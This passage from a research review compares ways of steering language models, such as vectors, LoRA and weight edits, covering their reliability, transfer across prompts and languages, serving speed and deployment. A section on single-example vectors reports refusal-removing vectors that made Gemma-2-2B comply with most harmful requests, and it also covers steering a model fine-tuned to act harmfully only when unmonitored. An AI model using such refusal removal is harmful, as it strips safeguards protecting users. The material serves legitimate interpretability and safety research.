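| Task vectors | 0.3 | 44.7 | 6.2 | 59.6% | 32.9% |

The paper's own edits, when combined, preserved ability far better than the other combinations, but MMLU and GSM8K scores did not reflect all of the damage. On the sycophancy questions, coherence fell from 90.2 with the sycophancy edit alone to 61.1 with all three edits, below the minimum used to choose the settings. In Qwen, coherence stayed above 80, but the GSM8K score fell to 69.6%.

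Edits for one trait also affected the others. In Qwen, the hallucination edit alone lowered the evil score from 69.9 to almost zero and the sycophancy score from 64.7 to 6.6. This may be because the three vectors share a direction, or because the edit makes the model less obedient to system prompts that ask for bad behaviour.

The unmodified models scored only about 4 for sycophancy without a prompt telling them to flatter, so the suppression test measures resistance to that instruction. A model that learned to flatter largely through training, like the April 2025 version of GPT-4o, might respond differently.

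None of these experiments includes a small trained module such as LoReFT or a gated vector. Heyman and Vandeputte's gated vectors at every layer averaged 96.4 on Llama-3.1-8B and 83.9 on Qwen2.5-7B for the same three traits, while Perin and colleagues' edit averaged 85.5 and 83.9. The two studies set different requirements for coherence, so these figures don't establish a ranking. Results from AxBench and SteerScope are even harder to compare with these because they mostly use topics. Trained modules beat difference-in-means vectors in AxBench and SteerScope, and the weight edit usually beats such vectors in the experiments in this section, but a developer can't infer from this whether the edit or a trained module would reduce flattery more.

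## Tests on inputs unlike the training data

Developers usually build a module from examples in one format and one language, but users send the model very different inputs. A module that makes comments on English poems more candid may have less effect on comments about a business plan written in Korean. Researchers have tested transfer to new prompts, new languages and behaviours absent from training, and transfer from fewer or different training examples.

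### New prompts

Early studies of steering vectors mostly reported average effects, which can hide large differences between prompts. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, measured the effect on each prompt separately. They computed difference-in-means vectors for 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, mostly about a model's personality and attitudes. For each test question, they varied the steering factor from −1.5 to 1.5, subtracted the model's score for the unwanted answer from its score for the wanted one at each factor, and fitted a straight line to the differences.

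A positive slope means the vector works as intended. In several sets, the slope was negative for almost half of the questions, so adding the vector made the wanted answer less likely for them.

Some of the variation came from the answer format. For one behaviour the vector worked better when the wanted answer was B, and for another it worked better when the wanted answer was A, although each letter had been the wanted answer equally often in training. Correcting for the model's general preference for a letter wouldn't remove this bias, because the bias affects how far steering moves the answer.

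Tan and colleagues also added instructions to the prompts that encouraged or discouraged the behaviour. Vectors that worked well on the original prompts mostly worked well on the altered ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89 for Llama-2-7B and 0.69 for Qwen-1.5-14B. The effects were weaker on average on the altered prompts, especially in Qwen. Transfer was somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under both prompts. This is inconvenient for developers, who often need steering most when the model doesn't already behave as they want.

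### Predicting which behaviours a vector can control

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied why steering vectors have uneven effects. In their tests on Llama-2-7B, steering moved about a third of the answers in the wrong direction, ranging from 3% to 50% across 36 behaviours. Seven ways of writing the training prompts gave quite different vectors, but none clearly worked better than the others.

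The best predictor was agreement between the training examples. Each pair of examples gives one difference between activations, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. If two pairs give the differences (2, 1) and (2, −1), their average is (2, 0), which has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with each. If the differences are (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the similarity is only 0.32, so the vector describes neither pair well. Behaviours with higher agreement showed larger effects and fewer changes in the wrong direction. So did behaviours whose positive and negative examples separated clearly along the vector.

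The vectors in the main tests were unreliable, and more examples of the same kind would probably not help. Those vectors came from 250 examples, and repeated samples of 200 or more examples already gave almost identical vectors, with cosine similarities above 0.99.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended this work to six newer models and 38 datasets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio:

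SNR = ‖v‖² / (variance of the positive activations + variance of the negative activations)

Here v is the difference-in-means vector, and each variance is a total over all dimensions. Across models, layers and datasets, this ratio correlated at 0.76 with the slope that Tan and colleagues introduced, which means it accounts for 58% of the slope's variance. Part of the correlation may be automatic, since a longer v both raises the ratio and changes the activations more at the same steering factor. But agreement between examples, which doesn't depend on the length of v, predicted the slope almost as well.

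In simulated data with a known true direction, the ratio was high mainly when v pointed close to that direction (rank correlation 0.91). This supports the idea that steering fails when the examples don't reveal a consistent direction, though the evidence from real models is only correlational.

These measures seem better for choosing behaviours than for choosing layers. The rank correlation was 0.72 after controlling for the layer and 0.56 after controlling for the dataset. Nguyen and colleagues had also found that picking the layer with the clearest separation often did worse than picking one at random.

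### Stress tests with a fixed steering factor

Ding, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *FaithSteer-BENCH*, tested whether fixed vectors keep working when conditions change and nobody readjusts the steering factor. They ran all six of their stress tests on refusal:

- computing the vector from 10% of the examples;
- telling the model that an AI governance body is evaluating it;
- adding a competing rule, such as always taking the side of humans;
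- labelling the answers 1 and 2 instead of A and B;
- encoding the question in Base64, which turns text into a string of letters, digits and symbols;
- translating the question into Chinese.

They measured the average probability of the wanted answer and divided the result under stress by the normal result. These are the ratios for difference-in-means vectors:

| Model | 10% of examples | Evaluation role | Competing rule | New labels | Base64 | Chinese |
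|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.82 | 1.03 | 0.66 | 0.94 |
| Llama-2-13B | 0.99 | 1.15 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 0.64 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.92 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.98 | 1.07 | 0.83 | 0.97 | 0.83 | 1.03 |

Ding and colleagues conclude that steering is brittle and that Base64 encoding degrades it most consistently. However, the ratio compares total probabilities rather than the increase from steering, and the stress results include no unsteered model. With Base64, the probability of the wanted answer was between 0.48 and 0.51 on all four models, about what guessing between two answers would give. The models may have been unable to decode the questions, in which case the test provides little evidence about steering.

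The ratio can also be high when steering is weak. Gemma-7B with a difference-in-means vector was the only combination to pass the robustness test, which requires every ratio to be at least 0.80. Its probability of the wanted answer started at only 0.58 and fell to 0.48, a ratio of 0.83.

Steering looks worse in the hallucination results, but these probably contain an error, because all 15 normal scores for Llama-2-7B are identical to those for a different behaviour. The competing rule gives the most useful evidence because it lowered the probability on three of the four models while leaving the question readable, but it might have had the same effect without steering.

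### New languages

Yang and colleagues used a better measure of transfer in SteerScope because they subtracted the unsteered model's score in each language. They built the interventions from English examples, chose each steering factor in English, and then gave the model the same 20 instructions per concept in English, Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The gain is the increase in the overall score, and retention is:

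average gain in the four other languages / gain in English

For gated vectors at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, this is 0.867 / 0.947 = 0.92. The middle columns show the changes on Gemma-2-2B, with English first and the average of the other languages second:

| Method | Concept gain | Relevance loss | Fluency loss | Retention, 2B | Retention, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.96 / 1.03 | 0.11 / 0.20 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
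| Fixed prompt | 0.77 / 0.87 | 0.30 / 0.45 | 0.02 / 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 1.08 / 1.12 | 0.30 / 0.47 | 0.03 / 0.06 | 0.92 | 0.94 |
| Gated vectors, every layer | 1.31 / 1.34 | 0.48 / 0.58 | 0.07 / 0.05 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Gated vector, layer 20 | 0.78 / 0.66 | 0.59 / 0.52 | 0.38 / 0.34 | 0.82 | 0.93 |
| LoReFT | 1.21 / 1.09 | 0.42 / 0.57 | 0.04 / 0.10 | 0.79 | 0.80 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.17 / 0.88 | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.10 / 0.08 | 0.68 | 0.83 |
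| HyperSteer | 0.79 / 0.80 | 0.34 / 0.72 | 0.16 / 0.45 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Steering vector, RePS | 0.92 / 0.89 | 0.48 / 0.82 | 0.17 / 0.43 | 0.57 | 0.76 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.31 / 0.31 | 0.27 / 0.61 | 0.26 / 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| FLAS | 1.06 / 0.47 | 0.67 / 0.57 | 0.15 / 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.70 |

Most methods with low retention still produced the concept in other languages. The difference-in-means vector raised the concept score by 0.31 both in English and in other languages, but it lowered relevance and fluency about twice as much outside English. The overall score depends on all three, so its gain fell from 0.22 in English to 0.10 in other languages.

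One plausible explanation is that the later layers respond to the concept's direction similarly in every language, but the vector also contains other features of the English examples, and these disturb a Korean reply more than an English one. A small model may also have less ability to spare in its weaker languages. The larger model's results fit the second explanation, since its fluency loss from the vector grew only from 0.14 to 0.20. No experiment tested either explanation. The judge's instructions also don't include checking whether a reply is in the user's language, so a reply that switched to English could still score well.

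FLAS failed differently on the smaller model, where its concept gain fell by more than half. What its network learned from English activations may not apply to others. Dependence on the input can't be the whole explanation, though, because HyperSteer and the gated vectors also respond to activations, and their concept gains mostly held up.

On Gemma-2-9B, the difference-in-means vector kept a larger share of its gain in the other languages than LoReFT did, but its gain in those languages was smaller (0.30, compared with 0.73 for LoReFT).

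### Behaviours absent from training

Sun and colleagues tested HyperSteer, which generates steering vectors from written descriptions, on 500 AxBench descriptions that they had left out of training:

| Method | 2B, trained | 2B, new | 9B, trained | 9B, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HyperSteer, description only | 0.512 | 0.373 | 0.751 | 0.633 |
| HyperSteer, description and user's prompt | 0.547 | 0.480 | 0.842 | 0.760 |
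| HyperSteer, description and model's activations | 0.742 | 0.608 | 1.091 | 0.934 |
| Prompting | 0.731 | 0.762 | 1.075 | 1.091 |

All three versions scored lower on new descriptions, but the best version still beat ReFT-r1's separately trained vectors, which scored 0.509 and 0.630 on the concepts they were built for. Prompting involves no training on the descriptions, so the small differences in its scores between the two sets reflect only how much the sets differ in difficulty.

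Training on more descriptions greatly improved HyperSteer's score on new ones. Sun and colleagues trained it on sets of 10 to about 16,000 descriptions, and the score rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase. If this pattern continued, the next equal improvement would require about 160,000 descriptions.

The new descriptions come from the same collection of feature labels as the training descriptions, so they test new topics more than new kinds of behaviour. Jin and colleagues also found that their method, FLAS, did almost as well on new descriptions as on known ones, but they too used AxBench. Neither result shows that a network trained mostly on topics such as apple trees could produce a good vector for candour.

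### Training on a single example

At the other extreme, a developer may have only one example of the behaviour. The 2025 post *Do safety-relevant LLM steering vectors optimized on a single example generalize?* describes vectors trained to make one reply to one prompt more or less likely.

Some of these vectors transferred surprisingly well to new prompts. The researchers used a model that another group had fine-tuned to choose harmful actions only when the prompt implied that nobody was monitoring it. They trained each vector on one prompt where the model behaved well. Adding the best vector made the model choose the harmful action on 93.4% of the test prompts where it had behaved well. Subtracting it made the model behave well on 83.4% of the test prompts where it had chosen the harmful action. The group that fine-tuned the model had tried a difference-in-means vector built from the well-behaved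 prompts, but both adding and subtracting it led to harmful choices.

The results depended heavily on the training example. Of 24 vectors trained to stop Gemma-2-2B from refusing harmful requests, the best made it comply with 96.9% of the test requests, but only three exceeded 70%. For Llama-3.1-8B, the researchers tuned a single vector by checking its effect on a few other prompts, and it reached 93.1% compliance. So one example can be enough to train a vector, but the developer still needs more prompts to check whether it works.

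Another test used Gemma-2-2B, which usually continues with "Just kidding!" and corrects itself if its reply starts with a false statement, for example that Albert Einstein is best known as a musician. The vectors eliminated such phrases, but the model still switched to the correct information, without warning. A vector trained on one flattering reply could likewise suppress the word "wonderful" without making the feedback more candid.

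### Smaller training sets

Yang and colleagues also trained the methods on 6, 12, 36 and 72 of the 144 replies per concept and calculated what share of the full gain each method reached, keeping the steering factor fixed. HyperSteer and difference-in-means vectors reached a large share with only a few examples, while LoRA, FLAS, ReFT-r1 and gated vectors at every layer needed more.

HyperSteer's result is partly due to its network being shared across concepts. With six replies for each of the 50 concepts tested, the network had at least 300 replies to learn from. A developer with six replies for just one behaviour wouldn't have this advantage.

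In a separate test, Yang and colleagues trained each method on five different sets of 24 replies per concept. The table compares the average gains with the full-data gains from the English part of the language test:

| Method | 2B, 24 replies | 2B, full data | 9B, 24 replies | 9B, full data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt written for the concept | 0.79 | 0.84 | 1.06 | 1.03 |
| Gated vectors, every layer | 0.63 | 0.95 | 0.91 | 1.18 |
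| LoReFT | 0.53 | 0.88 | 0.59 | 0.92 |
| LoRA | 0.39 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 0.69 |
| HyperSteer | 0.25 | 0.58 | 0.71 | 0.91 |
| Steering vector, RePS | 0.20 | 0.63 | 0.58 | 0.88 |
| FLAS | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.17 | 0.85 |
| Difference-in-means vector | 0.03 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.35 |

The two tests used different instructions and sampling settings, so the comparison is approximate. The prompt uses no training replies and scored similarly in both, which suggests that the difference between the tests is small.

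When trained on 24 replies, gated vectors at every layer gained the most of any trained method on both models, even though they need more data to reach their full effect. The difference-in-means vector gained almost nothing on the smaller model, and its gain varied between training sets by more than the average gain. LoRA lost most of its effect on the larger model and about half on the smaller one. Its training settings differed between the models, so this may not reflect a general weakness of LoRA.

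### Which differences recur across studies

The best-supported finding is that difference-in-means vectors work unevenly. Tan et al. and Braun et al. both found that the vectors moved many answers in the wrong direction, and Bhattarai and Alhanai confirmed on newer models that the effect depends strongly on the behaviour being steered. All three studies used multiple-choice questions, largely from the same collection, so the size of the problem in ordinary conversation is less certain.

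The evidence on languages and on data requirements comes from a single benchmark, SteerScope. In the language tests, prompting, LoRA and gated vectors at every layer retained more of their gain than LoReFT, HyperSteer and FLAS on both models. Difference-in-means vectors retained their gain poorly only on the smaller model. The amount of data that LoRA and HyperSteer needed changed considerably with model size.

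None of the reliability studies tested LoRA, LoReFT or gated vectors, so it is unknown whether trained modules have the opposite of the intended effect on fewer prompts. Tcheng and Zhu's trained modules badly damaged a robot's performance on tasks outside the training set, which is some reason for caution. A developer who wants less flattery can check for reversed effects by comparing the replies to each test prompt with and without the module and counting how many became more flattering.

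## Storage, speed, switching and use in practice

An operator who has found a suitable intervention still has to store it, run it for many users at once and replace it when the model changes. At two bytes per parameter, these are the file sizes for Llama-3.1-8B:

| What the operator stores | Parameters | File size |
|---|---|---|
| One steering vector | 4,096 | 8 KB |
| Steering vector at every layer | 131,072 | 262 KB |
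| Rank-8 adapter after every layer | 2,097,152 | 4.2 MB |
| Rank-8 LoRA on all seven projections | 20,971,520 | 42 MB |
| Complete fine-tuned model | About 8 billion | 16 GB |

The space for one more fine-tuned model would hold about 380 of these LoRA modules or almost two million single vectors.

An instruction in the prompt takes up almost no disk space, but the model must keep the instruction's keys and values in memory while generating text. For Llama-3.1-8B, these are 2 × 1,024 numbers per token in each of 32 layers, or 131 KB per token. A 100-token instruction needs about 13 MB, more than the adapter and less than the LoRA. It also adds roughly 0.3% to the calculations for each new token, about as much as the LoRA.

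Wu argues in *On representation steering* that researchers should stop treating prompting as the resource-intensive option. An instruction takes up a smaller share of memory as the conversation grows. A 100-token instruction accounts for 2.4% of the stored keys and values in a context of 4,096 tokens, and 0.6% in one of 16,384.

### Costs before the first reply

Training needs much more memory than storage does. Adam keeps two running averages for every parameter it trains. At four bytes each, these averages take 64 GB for full fine-tuning of all 8 billion weights but only 0.17 GB for the rank-8 LoRA. Both methods also need memory for the model and its activations.

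Jin and colleagues separate one-time training, the set-up for each new concept, and the delay at each token. A fixed vector adds almost no delay but needs new set-up for every concept, while their flow network adds more delay but needs no new set-up. Prompting can also require set-up that measurements of delay don't include, such as AxBench's use of GPT-4o-mini to write the instructions.

### What a developer can fold into the weights

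A developer can merge a LoRA module by storing W + αBA in place of W. The new matrix has the same shape, so the merged model runs as fast as the original.

Merging gives every user on that server the same strength, α. If one user wants α = 1 and another wants α = 0, a server with a separate module calculates Wx for both and adds BAx only for the first. After merging, it can only calculate (W + BA)x. The second user then needs another 16 GB copy of the model, or a correction that subtracts BAx and takes as much computation as the separate module did. Changing the strength of a merged module means rewriting the weights. Subtracting BA may not restore the original weights exactly because of rounding, so it's safer to keep the original file.

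Storing a constant vector as a bias removes the need for code that intervenes at run time. Llama's MLPs have no biases, so the developer has to add one and use software that accepts it. A bias acts on every token, so this method doesn't work for a vector meant for only four prompt tokens.

A gated vector can't be merged into a matrix or a bias, because the gate isn't linear. Suppose the vector's strength is ReLU(x − 1), where x measures how far the activation points in some direction. The strength is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1, and 2 at x = 3. A matrix with a bias can only produce strengths that lie on a straight line, and a line that is 0 at x = 0 and x = 1 is also 0 at x = 3.

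Even a linear adapter on the residual stream generally can't be merged into the model's existing weights. It multiplies the whole stream, including everything earlier layers added, and no single weight matrix produces that sum. Moving the multiplication into the next layer's matrices doesn't work either, because the model first rescales the stream by its length, which the adapter has changed.

### Measured speed

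Many operators run models with vLLM, open-source software that processes tokens from many users' requests together. Xu, Mei and colleagues (2025) built EasySteer to add steering to it. When vLLM loads a model, EasySteer wraps each layer in code that applies the vector to the layer's output and passes the result on, so nobody has to rewrite the model.

They measured its speed on a model with 1.5 billion parameters and 28 layers. The table gives the loss in tokens per second compared with vLLM without steering, calculated from their figures:

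| Vectors applied | One request, up to 128 tokens | One request, up to 2,048 tokens | Batch, up to 128 tokens | Batch, up to 2,048 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer | 10.6% | 13.6% | 10.3% | 4.2% |
| All layers | 21.3% | 16.2% | 12.3% | 6.5% |
| Three vectors at all layers | 34.4% | 23.0% | 18.9% | 9.4% |

Adding a vector takes very little arithmetic, so most of this delay probably comes from the surrounding code. A larger model spends more time on each layer, so the same delay should be a smaller share of the total.

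All the vectors in this test were zeros, which kept the replies the same length, so the table does not measure control. Real steering can change the length of a reply, which may affect the total time more than the drop in tokens per second does. In a separate test, vectors that discourage overthinking shortened a model's reasoning by 40%. Even at 16.2% fewer tokens per second, such a reply would finish about 28% sooner.

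EasySteer processed long batches 10.8 times as fast as pyreft and 22.3 times as fast as repeng, two earlier steering libraries. On single requests, it was only 1.6 to 2.0 times as fast. The older libraries run on software without vLLM's batching, which probably explains most of the larger speedup on long batches.

Later measurements show that the speed of steering depends heavily on CUDA graphs, which are recorded sequences of operations that a graphics processor can replay without waiting for instructions from the main processor. Steering code written in Python usually interrupts the replay. *OrigaMI* (Blum, Silberstein and David, 2026) presents a system that includes the steering operations in the recording. On Llama-3.1-8B, steering one layer with this system increased the time between tokens by 1.2%, compared with 154% with NNsight and 443% with TransformerLens, two research tools that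 don't use CUDA graphs.

EasySteer's general mode also greatly slowed vLLM in these tests, while a newer mode that keeps CUDA graphs intact was about as fast as OrigaMI. The example code in the EasySteer paper turns CUDA graphs off. If the benchmark also turned them off for the unsteered model, the losses in the table understate the slowdown compared with a normal server.

EasySteer's fastest mode handles only simple vectors. More complex interventions interrupt the graph and can cut throughput by up to 39%, and the optimised mode doesn't support conditional steering. OrigaMI does support it, and reduced throughput by an average of 1.84% across four models and nine applications, some of which only read activations. Running sparse autoencoders reduced throughput much more, by up to 29.9% when they read five layers. Steering with one known feature avoids this slowdown.

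### Switching between users and behaviours

Standard vLLM doesn't let operators read or change activations. *vLLM Hook v1* (Ko, Fang and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM plug-in that adds this ability and lets each request set its own vector, layers and steering factor. Because vLLM batches requests together, the software must also track which tokens belong to which request. The plug-in described in *vLLM Lens* uses the boundaries between requests to steer each one separately.

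OrigaMI keeps a table with one bit for each combination of request and application, and that bit sets whether the application acts on the request. Operators can also switch an application on or off for the whole server in microseconds. Without such a system, they may have to restart vLLM, which took 28 seconds for Llama-3.1-8B and 60 seconds for Qwen3-32B, and no users get replies during the restart.

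Per-user steering can conflict with prompt caching, which saves time when many conversations begin with the same system prompt. vLLM can calculate the prompt's keys and values once and reuse them, but a vector that acts on the prompt changes them, so a steered user and an unsteered one can't share them. OrigaMI doesn't yet support different applications for requests that share a stored prompt.

LoRA modules are easier to switch because they all have the same form. Blum and colleagues point to Punica and S-LoRA, two systems that keep one base model in memory and choose a LoRA for each request. This approach can also work on specialised chips. Apple's Neural Engine normally fixes a model's weights at compilation, but *Orion* (2026) passes the LoRA matrices in as inputs, so an app can replace them without recompiling the model.

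| Method | Setting per request | Changing the strength | Access needed while running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes | Reword it | Input text only |
| Separate vector or adapter | Yes, with suitable software | Change the steering factor | Activations |
| Separate LoRA | Yes, with suitable software | Change the steering factor | Inputs and outputs of weight matrices |
| Merged LoRA or other weight edit | No | Rewrite the weights | None |
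| Full fine-tuning | No | Mix old and new weights | None |

Combining behaviours is easy in software. When two vectors act at the same place, EasySteer can add them or give one priority. But the behaviours may not combine well. Perin and colleagues found that three weight edits together made replies much less coherent.

People who use a closed model through a company's interface usually cannot access its weights or activations. They can change the prompt or use whatever fine-tuning the company offers.

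### Ratings on eight criteria

Ostermann and colleagues compare methods on eight criteria. A plus means that published work commonly demonstrates the quality, a minus that it regularly reports a limitation, and a zero that the evidence is mixed, thin or dependent on the task. These are their ratings for the main families:

| Criterion | Prompting | Full fine-tuning | Adapters | LoRA | Difference-based vectors | ReFT |
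|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | + | + | + | + | + |
| Generalisation | 0 | + | + | + | 0 | + |
| Specificity (few side effects) | 0 | − | 0 | 0 | + | + |
| Compute efficiency | + | − | + | + | + | 0 |
| Data efficiency | + | − | − | 0 | + | 0 |
| Composability | + | − | + | + | 0 | 0 |
| Usability | + | − | − | − | 0 | 0 |
| Reversibility | + | − | + | + | + | + |

They ran no new experiments and call the ratings "indicative rather than definitive", though some rest on measurements. For example, difference-based vectors get a plus for specificity because they lowered MMLU scores by only 2% to 4%, and a plus for data efficiency because about 80 to 100 pairs of examples are enough for a stable vector. MMLU is a narrow test of specificity, however. In SteerScope, difference-in-means vectors made replies less relevant and less fluent, which MMLU wouldn't detect.

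In other cases the evidence doesn't match the criterion. Ostermann and colleagues define reliability as stable behaviour across repeated trials and varied inputs, but they support their rating for adapters and LoRA with studies showing accuracy close to that of full fine-tuning. They give ReFT a plus for specificity because developers can choose the layers and tokens it acts on, which is a design feature, not a measurement of side effects.

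Usability is mostly a matter of judgement, and the paper acknowledges that there is too little research on the usability of steering to evaluate it in a structured way. It cites no study for the composability of prompts. It gives LoRA a plus for composability, although its main text calls combining several modules cleanly challenging. Reversibility follows from how each method works, but the minus for full fine-tuning seems too harsh. The paper argues that reverting requires retraining from the base model, but an operator who kept the original file can load it instead.

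### Apple's adapters

Apple provides the best-documented case of small modules in a shipped product. For version 26 of its operating systems, it let app developers train LoRA modules for its on-device language model, which has about 3 billion parameters. Apple's *Foundation Models adapter training* recommends 100 to 1,000 examples for basic tasks and at least 5,000 for complex ones. A Mac with 32 GB of memory was enough for training.

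Each module is about 160 MB, nearly four times the size of the rank-8 LoRA for the much larger Llama model. At two bytes per parameter, that would be 80 million parameters, or almost 3% of Apple's model. Apple advised developers to keep modules out of the app's main download and host them on a server, so each user fetches only the one that fits their device.

Maintenance was the larger burden. A module works only with the model version it was trained on, so developers had to train another whenever Apple updated the model. Apple recommended trying prompts and tool calls first. It suggested a module when prompts weren't accurate or consistent enough, or when long prompts full of examples slowed the app down.

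Apple has since ended the programme. The last version of the toolkit doesn't work with version 27 of the operating systems, and a reply in the developer forum thread *Adapter Training Toolkit* confirms that support has stopped, without giving a reason. Apple still uses such modules itself. Its June 2026 announcement of new models describes specialised image-model adapters that power editing features in Photos and Image Playground, but mentions none for the language models.

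Apple's use of LoRA modules shows that a company can distribute them to ordinary devices, and that keeping them compatible with a changing model takes continuing work. It provides little evidence about how well the modules control a model, because Apple's published evaluations compare whole models and finished features. Apple left app developers to test the quality and safety of their own modules.

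### Use inside AI companies

Most documented uses of activations in deployed systems involve reading them rather than changing them. According to Blum and colleagues, Google has put probes that detect misuse into the public version of Gemini, and Anthropic has evaluated a series of increasingly sophisticated probes on real traffic, running those that need more compute only on suspicious requests. A probe can raise an alarm without changing the reply, so its mistakes do less damage than a badly chosen steering vector would.

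Laboratories also examine models' internals before release. Blum and colleagues cite such investigations in Anthropic's system cards for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Mythos Preview, but don't specify whether the investigations used steering vectors. Even if they did, a vector used to study a model in a controlled test doesn't need to preserve the model's other abilities for millions of users.

Research interest in steering is growing quickly from a low base. Ostermann and colleagues searched the abstracts of major language-technology conferences and NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference. In 2025, 188 papers mentioned steering, up from 3 in 2020, while 1,795 mentioned prompting.

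The software for deploying steering is more mature than the evidence that steering controls deployed models well. Ko and colleagues present steering as a way to correct a model without taking it out of service, but they demonstrate the feature without measuring its side effects. Blum and colleagues used random vectors for models that had no published ones, which is enough to measure speed, and confirmed that a refusal vector worked as intended on Llama-3.1-8B. An operator who wants to reduce flattery would still have to measure, on the server that will run the model, how candid the replies are and what else has changed.
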